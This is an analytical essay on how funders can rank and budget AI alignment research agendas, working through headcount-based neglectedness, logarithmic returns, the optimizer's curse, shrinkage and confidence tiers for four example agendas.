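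That result covers technical research as a single option, so it can't help with a choice between reverse engineering and chain-of-thought monitoring. Respondents also seem to have read the question differently. One commenter guessed that some wanted everything to grow, while others assumed a fixed total and so had to mark something down. One respondent wrote that all the options were extremely important, so their answers mostly reflected which seemed most neglected. A funder who multiplied that person's ratings by neglectedness would again count neglectedness twice.

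The choice of experts can reverse an answer. CaML asked whether, at the margin, work on AI causing suffering on a vast scale matters more than work on existential risk. On average, forum voters disagreed (−1.2) and the expert panel agreed (+1.2). About five of the 14 panellists work mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI systems, so the disagreement is not surprising. The same bias is harder to spot when a panel of interpretability researchers rates interpretability.

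The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had 272 experts rate risks rather than research agendas. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. It did not assess tractability but proposes a separate study of how effective and tractable different remedies are. Risk ratings help estimate the value of solving a whole problem, but two agendas aimed at the same problem share that value, so it cancels out when a funder compares them.

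Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) presents an agenda, written with RAND and informed by more than 20 experts, that lists the most important and the most cost-effective security priorities separately. The most cost-effective are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important tend to need government action or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. Importance and cost-effectiveness could easily differ in alignment too, so a funder with a list of important agendas still needs to estimate the marginal value of funding each one.

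The most useful survey question for the calculation below would be "If effort on this agenda doubled, what share of the work within its reach would that complete?" None of these surveys included it. Respondents could answer with a number, which a funder could combine with a headcount without double counting.

### The sum for the four agendas

Without usable estimates of importance and tractability, a funder can start by setting both equal for all four agendas to show the effect of headcount alone. Suppose that solving everything an agenda could solve is worth 1,000 units, or 10 units per percentage point, and that each doubling of effort solves 10 per cent of the total. Under logarithmic returns, doubling effort adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm and a 1 per cent increase adds about 0.01, so a 1 per cent increase solves 10 × 0.01 / 0.693, or 0.144 percentage points. One more person on reverse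 engineering raises effort by 0.71 per cent, so the marginal value is 10 × 0.144 × 0.71, or about 1 unit.

If the agendas differ only in headcount, the ratios already worked out for an exponent of 1 apply. The marginal value is 4.5 times this figure for chain-of-thought monitoring, 6.3 times for emergent misalignment and 45 times for heuristic explanations. Changing the 1,000 units or the 10 per cent would scale every marginal value by the same factor, so these ratios would not change.

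The ratio of 45 applies only to a very small addition of effort. Adding one person increases the effort on heuristic explanations by a third, which lowers the ratio to 39 on the logarithmic curve. A grant for ten people would expand heuristic explanations from 3.2 FTEs (the count before rounding) to 13.2 and solve about 21 percentage points more of the problem, compared with one point if the grant went to reverse engineering. The ratio then falls to 21 because the later hires join a larger agenda.

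### Break-even ratios

The ratio of 45 assumes that the two agendas are equally important and tractable, which is almost certainly false, so it doesn't establish which is better. It does show how much they would have to differ to change the ranking. Heuristic explanations ranks above reverse engineering unless its importance times tractability is less than about 1/45 of reverse engineering's. For each pair, the smaller agenda ranks higher unless its importance times tractability is below the following fraction of the larger one's.

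| Smaller agenda | Against emergent misalignment | Against chain-of-thought monitoring | Against reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 1/7 | 1/10 | 1/45 |
| Emergent misalignment | | 1/1.4 | 1/6.3 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | | | 1/4.5 |

A break-even ratio is more informative to a funder than a score because it separates the count from the judgement. A score of 45 looks like a strong recommendation, but it rests on the unstated assumption that the agendas are otherwise equal. With a break-even ratio of 1/45, a critic can see exactly what to dispute. The funder also does not need to value preventing a catastrophe in units of good, because only the comparison between the two agendas matters.

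Splitting the fraction into parts makes it easier to judge. Suppose a sceptic thinks the premises of heuristic explanations have a 5 per cent chance of holding, compared with 50 per cent for reverse engineering. With equal ceilings, heuristic explanations are then a tenth as important. If the sceptic also thinks that doubling effort would achieve less than 1/4.5 as large a share of the agenda's potential as it would for reverse engineering, the product is below 1/45 and reverse engineering has the higher marginal value. Neither belief is extreme, but someone who gives the premises a 20 per cent chance would need an 18-fold gap in tractability to reach the same conclusion, which is much harder to defend.

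By contrast, the headcounts barely help a funder choose between emergent misalignment and chain-of-thought monitoring. Emergent misalignment loses its advantage if its importance times tractability is 30 per cent lower than monitoring's, and nobody can estimate either factor that closely. The funder can therefore set neglectedness aside and focus on what the two agendas could achieve.

These fractions also depend on the returns exponent and the grant size. With an exponent of 0.5, heuristic explanations needs about 1/7 of reverse engineering's importance times tractability, and for a ten-person grant under logarithmic returns it needs 1/21. Errors in the headcounts also make every entry in the table less certain.

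### Dividing a whole budget

Logarithmic returns also give a rule for dividing effort across the whole field. For each agenda *i*, let *wᵢ* be its importance times tractability and *xᵢ* its effort. Apart from a constant, the total good done is

$$\sum_i w_i \ln x_i$$

One more person on agenda *i* adds *wᵢ*/*xᵢ*. If this figure is higher for one agenda than for another, moving a person to it increases the total. At the best allocation, no such move helps, so *wᵢ*/*xᵢ* equals the same number λ for every agenda, and *xᵢ* = *wᵢ*/λ. Since the efforts must add up to the total available, *X*, the solution is

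$$x_i = X\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Effort on each agenda should therefore be proportional to its importance times its tractability. If one agenda scores three times as high as another, it should have three times as many people. The lower-scoring agenda should still have some people, because its first few would do more good than the last few on the higher-scoring one.

The rule splits effort evenly between agendas of equal worth. *Concave and convex altruism* makes the same point about any two causes with identical diminishing returns, arguing that a funder always does better by splitting money equally between them than unequally. If 100 people work on two equally valuable agendas, and each doubling of the people on an agenda solves another 10 per cent of its problem, a 90 to 10 split solves about 15 percentage points less in total than a 50 to 50 split.

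Comparing ideal with actual shares gives the same ranking as the marginal values. The ideal share is *wᵢ* divided by the sum of all the *w*'s, and the actual share is the agenda's headcount *Eᵢ* divided by *X*. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{\text{ideal share}}{\text{actual share}} = \frac{w_i}{E_i} \times \frac{X}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The last fraction is the same for every agenda, and *wᵢ*/*Eᵢ* is the marginal value. The table shows the result for the 199 people in the running example, first with equal weights and then with invented weights of 10, 5, 4 and 1.

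| Agenda | Actual share | Ideal share, equal weights | Ideal ÷ actual | Ideal share, weights 10:5:4:1 | Ideal ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 71% | 25% | 0.35 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 16% | 25% | 1.6 | 25% | 1.6 |
| Emergent misalignment | 11% | 25% | 2.2 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1.6% | 25% | 16 | 5% | 3.1 |

A ratio above 1 means the agenda has fewer people than it should. With the second set of weights, heuristic explanations is still the best place for the next person, even though it should have only a tenth as many people as reverse engineering.

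Ideal shares describe where the whole field should end up, so a funder shouldn't divide a single grant in those proportions. With equal weights and enough money for ten people, all ten should go to heuristic explanations, which would then have 13 people and still be the smallest agenda. Bringing it level with emergent misalignment would take about 19 hires. After that, the funder should split the money between the two until both reach the size of chain-of-thought monitoring.

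The rule can also be used backwards, to find the weights that would justify the present allocation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified published AI safety papers by subject. Between 2020 and 2025, the share on interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9 to 32.5 per cent, and the share on agent foundations, which studies goal-directed reasoning in theory, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. If papers measured effort and both allocations were ideal, the importance times tractability of agent foundations would have fallen from about a third of interpretability's to about a fiftieth.

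Probably no one made that judgement. *Whose Safety?* links the shift to the field's move towards large language models, as work on attacking and constraining them grew as chatbots spread. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort in a theoretical subject, and the 2020 percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 papers. Still, anyone who thinks the present allocation is about right should be willing to defend a ratio of fifty to one, and if they aren't, they have a reason to look at agent foundations.

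Since nobody knows the weights, one option is to replace them with the probability that each agenda is the best. A commenter on the forum thread *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying* quotes a rule of this kind from Daniel Kokotajlo. Under his rule, resources should go to each project roughly in proportion to one's credence that it will be the best, if returns are logarithmic and most of the impact will come from whichever project turns out best. A reply argues that this is false under at least one reasonable reading, in which each project's expected value is a logarithmic function of its funding.

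Total good in the allocation formula is proportional to the weights, so under uncertainty the funder should use each agenda's expected weight. If an agenda matters only when it turns out to be the best, its expected weight is the probability of that outcome times its weight in that case. The shortcut of allocating effort by probability alone therefore works only if every agenda would have the same weight if it were the best. Suppose one agenda has an 80 per cent chance of being the best, with a weight of 1 if it is, and another has a 20 per cent chance, with a weight of 10. The expected weights are 0.8 and 2, so the second should get 71 per cent of the effort instead of the 20 per cent the shortcut would give it.

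## How errors in the count pass into the ranking

On headcount alone, emergent misalignment beats chain-of-thought monitoring by a factor of 1.4. But the range for chain-of-thought monitoring runs from 10 to 100 people, so the true ratio could easily point the other way. Taking logarithms makes it easier to see which errors matter, because it turns a product of factors into a sum:

$$\ln(\text{marginal value}) = \ln I + \ln T - \eta \ln E$$

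*I* is importance, *T* is tractability, *E* is the effort count and η is the returns exponent. The equation omits a constant that is the same for every agenda. When η isn't 1, tractability changes with headcount. The last term accounts for this, so *T* here means the agenda's tractability at some standard size.

If a funder overestimates importance by a factor of two, the estimated marginal value doubles. It also doubles if the funder finds only half of the people and η is 1. If η is 0.5, the same undercount raises the estimate by only 41 per cent.

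### Undercounts that cancel and undercounts that don't

If every agenda really has 1.5 times as many people as the count shows, and η is 1, every estimated marginal value is 1.5 times too high, but the ratios between agendas don't change, so the ranking doesn't either. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* uses only public information, and Arb warns that its count is therefore off by an unknown factor. If that factor is the same for every agenda, it affects comparisons between alignment and other causes, but not the choice among agendas.

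The error in the count probably differs between agendas. Arb says the count mostly captures work that researchers can already write papers about. It is also more likely to miss company staff, who do much of the work on chain-of-thought monitoring, and people who study emergent misalignment under another name.

Let *u* be the true headcount divided by the estimate for the smaller of two agendas, and *v* the same for the larger. If importance and tractability are equal, their ranking reverses when *u*/*v* exceeds the ratio of the larger estimated headcount to the smaller. For emergent misalignment and chain-of-thought monitoring, that ratio is 1.4, so ten overlooked people on emergent misalignment would reverse the ranking if the count for chain-of-thought monitoring was right. Reversing the ranking of chain-of-thought monitoring and reverse engineering would take 110 overlooked people on the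 smaller agenda. If the overlooked people are on the larger agenda instead, the smaller one's lead is greater than estimated. If chain-of-thought monitoring has twice as many people as counted, emergent misalignment's advantage rises from 1.4 to 2.8.

Sometimes the error is a fixed number of people instead of a proportion. Any search might miss a few independent researchers, students and people with a side project, whatever the size of the agenda. The table shows the effect of missing five full-time equivalents in each count when η is 1.

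| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | True FTEs | Overstatement of marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 3.2 | 8.2 | 158% |
| Emergent misalignment | 22 | 27 | 22% |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 32 | 37 | 16% |
| Reverse engineering | 141 | 146 | 4% |

Adding five missing people to the count for heuristic explanations cuts the agenda's advantage over reverse engineering from 45 times to 18. An error of this size is plausible, because the review's entry for heuristic explanations names five researchers and lists a paper by two others. If the five named researchers all work on it full-time, the count is above the geometric mean of 3.2, and the agenda's marginal value is 37 per cent lower than a count of 3.2 implies. For an agenda this small, a list of names is a better starting point for the count than the middle of a range.

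### From a range to a reversal probability

A rank reversal is a case in which the agenda ranked lower in truth has the higher marginal value. To estimate how likely that is, a funder first has to turn each range into a log error, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the estimate. If the range is a 90 per cent interval and the logarithm has a normal distribution, its ends lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. So

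$$s = \frac{\ln(\text{high}/\text{low})}{3.29}$$

A tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 or 1 to 10, gives a log error of 0.70. The range of 10 to 50 for emergent misalignment gives 0.49, and the range of 100 to 200 for reverse engineering gives 0.21.

For two agendas, let the log gap be the difference between their estimated log marginal values. If the errors are independent, the log error of that difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, and

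$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\text{log gap}}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

The headcount for chain-of-thought monitoring is 1.41 times that for emergent misalignment, a log gap of 0.35. The combined log error is √(0.70² + 0.49²), or 0.85, so the gap is 0.41 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that the true order is reversed is 34 per cent. A funder who preferred emergent misalignment because of its lower headcount would therefore be wrong about a third of the time, even if the two agendas were otherwise identical.

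The exponent does not affect that figure, because it multiplies both the gap and the error. It matters once importance and tractability are also uncertain, because a lower exponent then shrinks the gap much more than the total error. The last two columns below assume that the funder has the same central estimate of importance times tractability for every agenda, with a hundredfold 90 per cent interval around it. This interval adds a log error of 1.40 per agenda. A hundredfold range is not extreme, since tractability alone can vary that much under the rule of thumb about tractability.

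| Agenda ranked higher | Agenda ranked lower | Headcount error only | With importance and tractability uncertain, η = 1 | Same, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Chain-of-thought monitoring | 34% | 44% | 47% |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reverse engineering | 2% | 24% | 35% |
| Emergent misalignment | Reverse engineering | 0.03% | 18% | 32% |
| Heuristic explanations | Emergent misalignment | 1% | 18% | 31% |
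| Heuristic explanations | Chain-of-thought monitoring | 1% | 15% | 29% |
| Heuristic explanations | Reverse engineering | under 0.01% | 4% | 17% |

When the headcounts and the other factors are all uncertain, only the comparison between the largest and smallest agendas is fairly safe, and even that depends on the exponent. If only the headcounts were uncertain, every comparison except the first would seem settled. For chain-of-thought monitoring and reverse engineering, perfect headcounts would reduce the 24 per cent only to 22 per cent.

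These probabilities depend on three assumptions. The first is that the ranges are 90 per cent intervals, which Arb doesn't state. At least seven agendas in its review have a range of 1 to 10 and at least five have 10 to 50, so Arb may have chosen convenient brackets instead of estimating each bound separately. If the ranges are 50 per cent intervals, the probability that headcount error reverses the order of chain-of-thought monitoring and reverse engineering rises from 2 to 20 per cent.

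The formula also assumes lognormal errors, so a count is as likely to be half the true number as double it. That symmetry is doubtful if searches miss people more often than they wrongly include them. The assumption that errors are independent is the most doubtful, because the same small team estimated every range and the same funder usually judges every agenda's importance.

### Averaging one over the headcount

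Uncertainty about a headcount also raises the average neglectedness. Suppose an agenda is equally likely to have 10 people or 100. One more person raises effort by 10 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second, for an average of 5.5 per cent. Using the average headcount of 55 would give only 1.8 per cent. The average of 1/*x* is always higher than one over the average of *x*, because 1/*x* rises steeply as *x* gets small.

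For a lognormal estimate with log error *s*, the average neglectedness is exp(*s*²) times the neglectedness at the average headcount. With a tenfold range, this factor is exp(0.49), or about 1.6. For chain-of-thought monitoring, the average headcount is 40, which gives a neglectedness of 2.5 per cent, but the average neglectedness is 4.0 per cent. The factor is 1.3 for emergent misalignment and under 1.05 for reverse engineering.

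The geometric mean lies between the two, so a funder who uses it understates average neglectedness by a smaller factor, exp(*s*²/2). Correcting for this favours the agendas with the widest ranges. Emergent misalignment's advantage over chain-of-thought monitoring falls from a factor of 1.4 to 1.25, while heuristic explanations' advantage over reverse engineering rises from 45 to 56.

A funder who wants to maximise expected value should make this correction in principle, but for very small agendas it depends on the least reliable part of the curve. With a range of 1 to 10, about half of the average of 1/*x* comes from the one-in-four chance that fewer than two people work on the agenda. At that size returns may still be increasing, so marginal value may not follow 1/*x*. I would apply the correction to chain-of-thought monitoring but not to heuristic explanations.

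### Why the winner usually disappoints

An agenda may rank first because few people work on it, or because the count missed half of the people who do. Agendas whose effort was undercounted will therefore be overrepresented near the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Even if every estimate is unbiased, a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect, on average, to get less value than estimated.

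Their simplest examples, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, use options with identical true values and independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. Suppose ten agendas have 20 people each, and the log error of each count has a standard deviation of 0.70. The smallest count will typically be about 7. The funder will think that this agenda is about three times as neglected as it is, and more neglected than the other nine, although all ten are the same size.

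Identical options are the worst case, because error alone decides which one comes first. When the options differ, the best one is more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, each one standard deviation better than the next. In their corrected 2007 results, the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. For estimates with a log error of 0.70, one standard deviation is a factor of two. So if the best of three agendas is twice as good as the second and four times as good as the third, a funder picks it about three times in four, and typically overestimates the value of whichever agenda comes first by a factor of almost 1.5.

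A disappointing result doesn't have to mean a bad choice. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the problem is over-optimism about the chosen option. If every estimate is equally uncertain and the funder starts with the same expectations of each agenda, the agenda with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though not as good as it looks.

A company that tests several versions of a product and adopts the best performer may overestimate that version's value, and may also pick the wrong version. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two problems. Suppose version A has a true value of 1.0 and an estimate of 1.5, while B has a true value of 1.2 and an estimate of 1.1. The company picks A and overestimates its value by 0.5. A's estimate is 0.3 above the true value of B, the best version. The difference, 0.2, is what the company loses by not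 picking B.

In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates were best for choosing a version, but correcting for selection often better predicted how well the winner would do. No correction was best for every purpose. A funder therefore might not need a correction to choose an agenda, but would need one to predict how much good the grant would do.

That reassurance about the choice is weaker for alignment agendas. In the basic setup of *Valuing Winners*, outcomes vary equally under both treatments, but the log errors of the four headcounts range from 0.21 to 0.70. An agenda with a very uncertain estimate is more likely to reach the top by luck, so the ranking itself may need correcting.

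### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, meaning what the funder would have believed without it. If the prior for log marginal value is normal with standard deviation τ, and the estimate has log error *s*, the adjusted log estimate is

$$w \times \text{estimate} + (1 - w) \times \text{prior mean}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

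The larger the error in an estimate, the more the estimate shrinks toward the prior mean. This can change the order of the estimates if their errors differ, but not if their errors are identical, because then every estimate shrinks by the same proportion.

In an invented example, a rough estimate with a log error of 1.5 puts one agenda at 8 times the marginal value of a typical agenda, and a careful estimate with a log error of 0.5 puts a second at 4 times. If τ is 1, the first estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2.25), or 0.31, and the second gets 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The adjusted values are 8 to the power 0.31, or 1.9, and 4 to the power 0.8, or 3.0, so the second agenda now ranks higher. Averaging over the uncertainty that remains, as in the case of 1/*x*, raises these to 2.7 and 3.4 without changing the order.

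Ben-Haim objects that this method needs somebody to supply the probability distributions. For headcounts, the other entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* offer a rough prior. The agendas with a numerical range centre on about 13 FTEs, with a log spread of about 1. Shrinking the running example's headcount towards 13 gives these figures.

| Agenda | Log error | Weight on the count | Original count | Adjusted count |
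|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 0.21 | 0.96 | 141 | 128 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 0.70 | 0.67 | 32 | 24 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.49 | 0.81 | 22 | 20 |
| Heuristic explanations | 0.70 | 0.67 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The ranking stays the same, but heuristic explanations' advantage over reverse engineering drops from 45 times to 25 times, and emergent misalignment's advantage over chain-of-thought monitoring from 1.4 times to 1.2 times.

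Someone who favours heuristic explanations could reply that 13 is the wrong reference point, because most theoretical agendas are small. Those with a figure in the review centre on about 3.5 FTEs, and shrinking towards 3.5 would leave the count almost unchanged. This reply is reasonable, and research on employer discrimination supports the general idea. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) ranked 97 large US companies by how much less often they contacted job applicants with distinctively Black names. Using each company's industry as well as its own results raised the expected correlation between the grades and the true ranking from 0.21 to 0.32. A funder should choose the reference group before seeing how it affects a favoured agenda.

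Shrinking can also go too far. If whoever wrote "1 to 10" had already considered how large such agendas usually are, the range already reflects the prior, and shrinking toward the prior would count the same information twice. A guess made in a few minutes from a list of papers needs more shrinking than a figure from someone who knows the field.

Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The funder sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option whose estimate could be most wrong, relative to its error, before the true result falls below that minimum. This tolerance is the log of the estimate minus the log of the minimum, divided by the log error. In the invented example, with a minimum of twice the typical value, the first agenda's rough estimate has a tolerance of 0.9 and the second's careful estimate has 1.4, so the second wins again. With a minimum of 6 times the typical value, the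 first has a tolerance of 0.2 and the second has none, so the first wins. The funder must choose a minimum instead of a prior, and one who insists on very high returns will favour the least certain estimates.

### Errors that go together

The errors in different agendas' estimates may share a cause. Smith and Winkler give an example with two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so on average the winner looks better than it is. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the winner's estimate is right on average. Positive correlation therefore reduces the winner's expected overestimate. It also makes rankings more reliable, because the shared part of the error cancels when the estimates are compared.

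In alignment, one such common cause is uncertainty about how hard the problem is. The review labels many agendas by the difficulty they aim to handle. Reverse engineering and heuristic explanations both target the "worst case", in which models seek power and hide their intentions from the start. Emergent misalignment targets a less extreme "pessimistic" case. A funder who overestimates the probability of the worst case will also overestimate the importance of the first two agendas. This error largely cancels when the funder compares them with each other, but not when comparing either with emergent misalignment.

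Suppose that errors in importance times tractability have a correlation of 0.5 between chain-of-thought monitoring and reverse engineering. The probability that their order is reversed then falls from 24 to 17 per cent.

The errors in one agenda's factors can be correlated as well. Write *c* for the covariance between the log errors of two factors. The variance of the log marginal value is then

$$s_I^2 + s_T^2 + \eta^2 s_E^2 + 2c_{IT} - 2\eta c_{IE} - 2\eta c_{TE}$$

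A boundary error affects the estimates of both importance and effort. If a funder draws the agenda so broadly that both estimates double, the two errors cancel when η is 1, but make the marginal-value estimate 41 per cent too high when η is 0.5.

Someone who likes an agenda may overrate both its importance and its tractability, and errors correlated in this way tend to make the ranking less reliable. If each estimate has a log error of 0.99 and the errors are independent, the product of the two has the hundredfold range. With a correlation of 0.5, the range becomes about 280-fold, and the probability that chain-of-thought monitoring and reverse engineering are ranked in the wrong order rises from 24 to 28 per cent.

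A funder who doesn't know about half of an agenda's researchers probably doesn't know about their failed attempts either. The funder then undercounts the effort and overestimates the tractability, and both errors push the agenda up the ranking.

A related mistake is to multiply the factors' averages when the factors depend on each other. For example, a problem might be equally likely to be large and hard, with importance 100 and tractability 1, or small and easy, with importance 1 and tractability 100. The product is 100 either way, but each factor averages 50.5, so multiplying the averages gives about 2,550, roughly 25 times the correct figure. If large problems were the easy ones, multiplying the averages would give too low a figure. The funder can avoid both errors by writing down a few scenarios, multiplying the factors within each, and averaging the results.

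### Confidence sets and tiers

Pairwise probabilities don't directly give the range of ranks an agenda might have. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for finding such a range and illustrates it with five areas of the United States ranked by children's upward mobility. Trenton came third. Its estimated mobility was clearly below Linton's and clearly above Albany's, but too close to that of the other two areas to tell which was higher, so its rank could be anything from second to fourth.

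The comparisons need wider margins than usual because they must all be correct at once. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), a guide to software for these calculations, sets the margins by simulation. The simulation draws random errors for every option, finds the largest difference between any pair relative to its standard error, and repeats. The value that this largest difference exceeds only 5 per cent of the time is then multiplied by each comparison's standard error to give its margin. For the four agendas this multiplier is about 2.5, compared with 1.96 for a single comparison.

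If headcount is the only source of error, two log gaps are more than 2.5 times their combined log error: reverse engineering versus emergent misalignment, and reverse engineering versus heuristic explanations. The 95 per cent rank sets, counted from the highest marginal value, are as follows.

- Heuristic explanations and emergent misalignment could each rank anywhere from first to third.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring could have any rank.
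- Reverse engineering could be third or fourth.

These sets guard against a mistake in any of the six comparisons, so they are more cautious than the 2 per cent reversal probability for chain-of-thought monitoring and reverse engineering might suggest. If importance and tractability are uncertain over a hundredfold range, none of the gaps is large enough to settle the order of any two agendas, and every agenda could have any rank.

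The same method can answer a narrower question, which agendas could be the best. With headcount error only, it excludes just reverse engineering.

The 95 per cent guarantee applies only to estimates whose standard errors come from data, such as test scores from a sample of pupils, and not to intervals that somebody guessed. A funder might prefer to simulate headcounts from the ranges and record how often each agenda gets each rank. This gives sensible probabilities if the ranges are honest beliefs, but it doesn't replace a confidence set. Mogstad and colleagues show that ranges of ranks produced by simple resampling can miss the true rank too often when there are more than two options, and earlier work found that they perform poorly when some options are nearly equal.

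Long rankings are less informative than short ones. Mogstad and colleagues could rank the 50 most populous areas fairly precisely, but when they included every area in the country, they often couldn't tell whether a given one had high or low mobility. They also looked at an experiment that helped low-income families in and around Seattle move to "high-opportunity" neighbourhoods, the top third by estimated mobility. A neighbourhood's place in that third could have been due to statistical error. A funder who listed the most neglected third of the review's 70 or so agendas would run the same risk with much worse data.

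Reporting tiers is more honest, and Kline and colleagues offer a rule for drawing them. A correct ranking of two companies scores λ, a wrong one scores −1, and a tie scores 0. Ranking one above the other therefore raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds 1/(1 + λ). They set λ at 0.25, so a wrong ranking loses four times as much as a correct one gains, and the threshold is 80 per cent. The 97 companies then fell into four grades, with an expected 5 per cent of pairs in the wrong order.

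Applying this rule to the reversal probabilities gives the following tiers.

| What is uncertain | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcounts only | Heuristic explanations | Emergent misalignment, chain-of-thought monitoring | Reverse engineering |
| Importance and tractability too, η = 1 | Heuristic explanations | The other three | |
| Importance and tractability too, η = 0.5 | All four | | |

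In the second row, emergent misalignment has an 82 per cent chance of beating reverse engineering, just above the threshold, but chain-of-thought monitoring has only a 76 per cent chance of beating reverse engineering. Chain-of-thought monitoring can't share a tier with both agendas if they are in different tiers. Putting reverse engineering in its own tier would gain 0.02 on the first pair and lose 0.05 on the second, so all three share a tier. In the third row, the chance that heuristic explanations beats reverse engineering is above the threshold, but its chances against the other two are well below it, so no consistent division is worth making.

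A funder who is more willing to accept mistakes could set a lower threshold and get more tiers. The funder should publish the threshold, the returns exponent and the assumed range for importance times tractability, because in this example those choices determine whether there are three tiers or one.

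## From a ranking to a grant

Alignment researchers and their funders read the same papers and mostly want the same outcome, so an agenda may be small because they looked at it and thought little of it. In that case, a funder who backs it for its low headcount is betting against people who may know more. The rankings so far don't account for this, because they treat a small headcount as an accident.

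### Have other funders already evened things out?

If all the other funders shared one's aims, knew what each agenda was worth and always gave the next dollar where it did the most good, they would move money to any agenda with a higher marginal value until the advantage was gone. Effort would end up proportional to importance times tractability, as under the rule for dividing a whole budget. Reverse engineering would have 45 times as many people as heuristic explanations because its importance times tractability was 45 times as high, and the next hire would do equal good on either. Agendas with nobody on them would be worse than the rest, since even their first researcher would add less than one more researcher on a staffed agenda.

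Nobody thinks funders are quite that good, so the useful question is how much a headcount reveals about an agenda's worth. Suppose a funder has no view about which of two agendas is worth more. Let *k* be the share of the variation in log headcounts that reflects real differences in worth, with fashion, accident and other people's aims accounting for the rest. If the larger agenda has *R* times as many people, the funder's best guess is that it is worth *R* to the power *k* times as much. Under logarithmic returns, the smaller agenda's advantage is then

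$$\frac{R}{R^{k}} = R^{\,1-k}$$

| Smaller agenda, compared with reverse engineering | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.75 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 45 | 17 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Trusting other people's judgement therefore has the same effect as lowering the returns exponent. A *k* of 0.5 gives the same advantages as an exponent of 0.5. The discount should cover only what others know and the funder doesn't. If the funder's importance scores come from the same experts who chose where to work, their opinion is already in the scores.

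The objection is stronger for agendas than for whole causes. Many people choose a cause out of sympathy or habit, but a researcher deciding between two alignment agendas has usually compared them.

Even so, the evidence is against a *k* close to 1. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates researchers' productivity from what they would pay for more resources, and finds that allocating those resources better would be worth a very large amount. That study compares researchers, not topics, but it would be odd if funders allocated money perfectly across topics and badly across researchers. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, sorted the scientific literature into 91,726 topics and matched them to $203 billion of project funding. A topic's prominence, which measures its visibility and momentum, explained over a third of the variance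 in funding. This pattern would appear whether funders followed fashion or recognised promising topics, so it is little evidence about *k* either way.

Alignment also has few people who could do this evening out. Between 30 and 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and they don't have time to pursue some promising opportunities. One funder, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money, so other funders can't easily correct its mistakes.

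Informed people also disagree about the agendas in the running example. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious research. Buck, another LessWrong user, replied that he was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's work, but thought mechanistic interpretability was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have done instead. Plenty of interpretability researchers would reject his opinion, but when experts disagree this much, headcounts can't come from an accurate judgement they all share. A *k* of about a half seems a reasonable starting point, though it is a guess.

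### Why an agenda is small

A funder who knows why an agenda is small can estimate its advantage better than by guessing *k* alone. Any part of the size gap that comes from a cause unrelated to worth counts in full toward that advantage, however well informed everyone else is. Suppose publishing incentives cut the heuristic explanations agenda to a third of the size it would otherwise be, and a shortage of people able to evaluate it halves what is left. Those two causes explain a factor of 6 in the 45-fold size gap, leaving a factor of 7.5 unexplained. With a *k* of 0.5, the unexplained factor shrinks to 2.7, so the agenda's advantage is 6 × 2.7, or about 16.

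Several causes do leave good work undone:

- **Commercial aims.** Companies pay for research that improves their products and have less reason to pay for work that mainly benefits others. The AI company Thinking Machines, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), offers up to $50,000 of credits on its own platform for safety research on open-weight models, a kind of model it had just released. Good research may come of this, but the company's position shaped the choice of subject.
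- **Publishability.** *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) finds that unusual research is a gamble that doesn't pay enough in citations to be worth the risk to a scientist's career. A funder who doesn't care about citations can pay for it.
- **Missing skills.** If few alignment researchers know the necessary mathematics, a promising agenda can stay small for years. This leaves value only for a funder who can train people or recruit them from outside.

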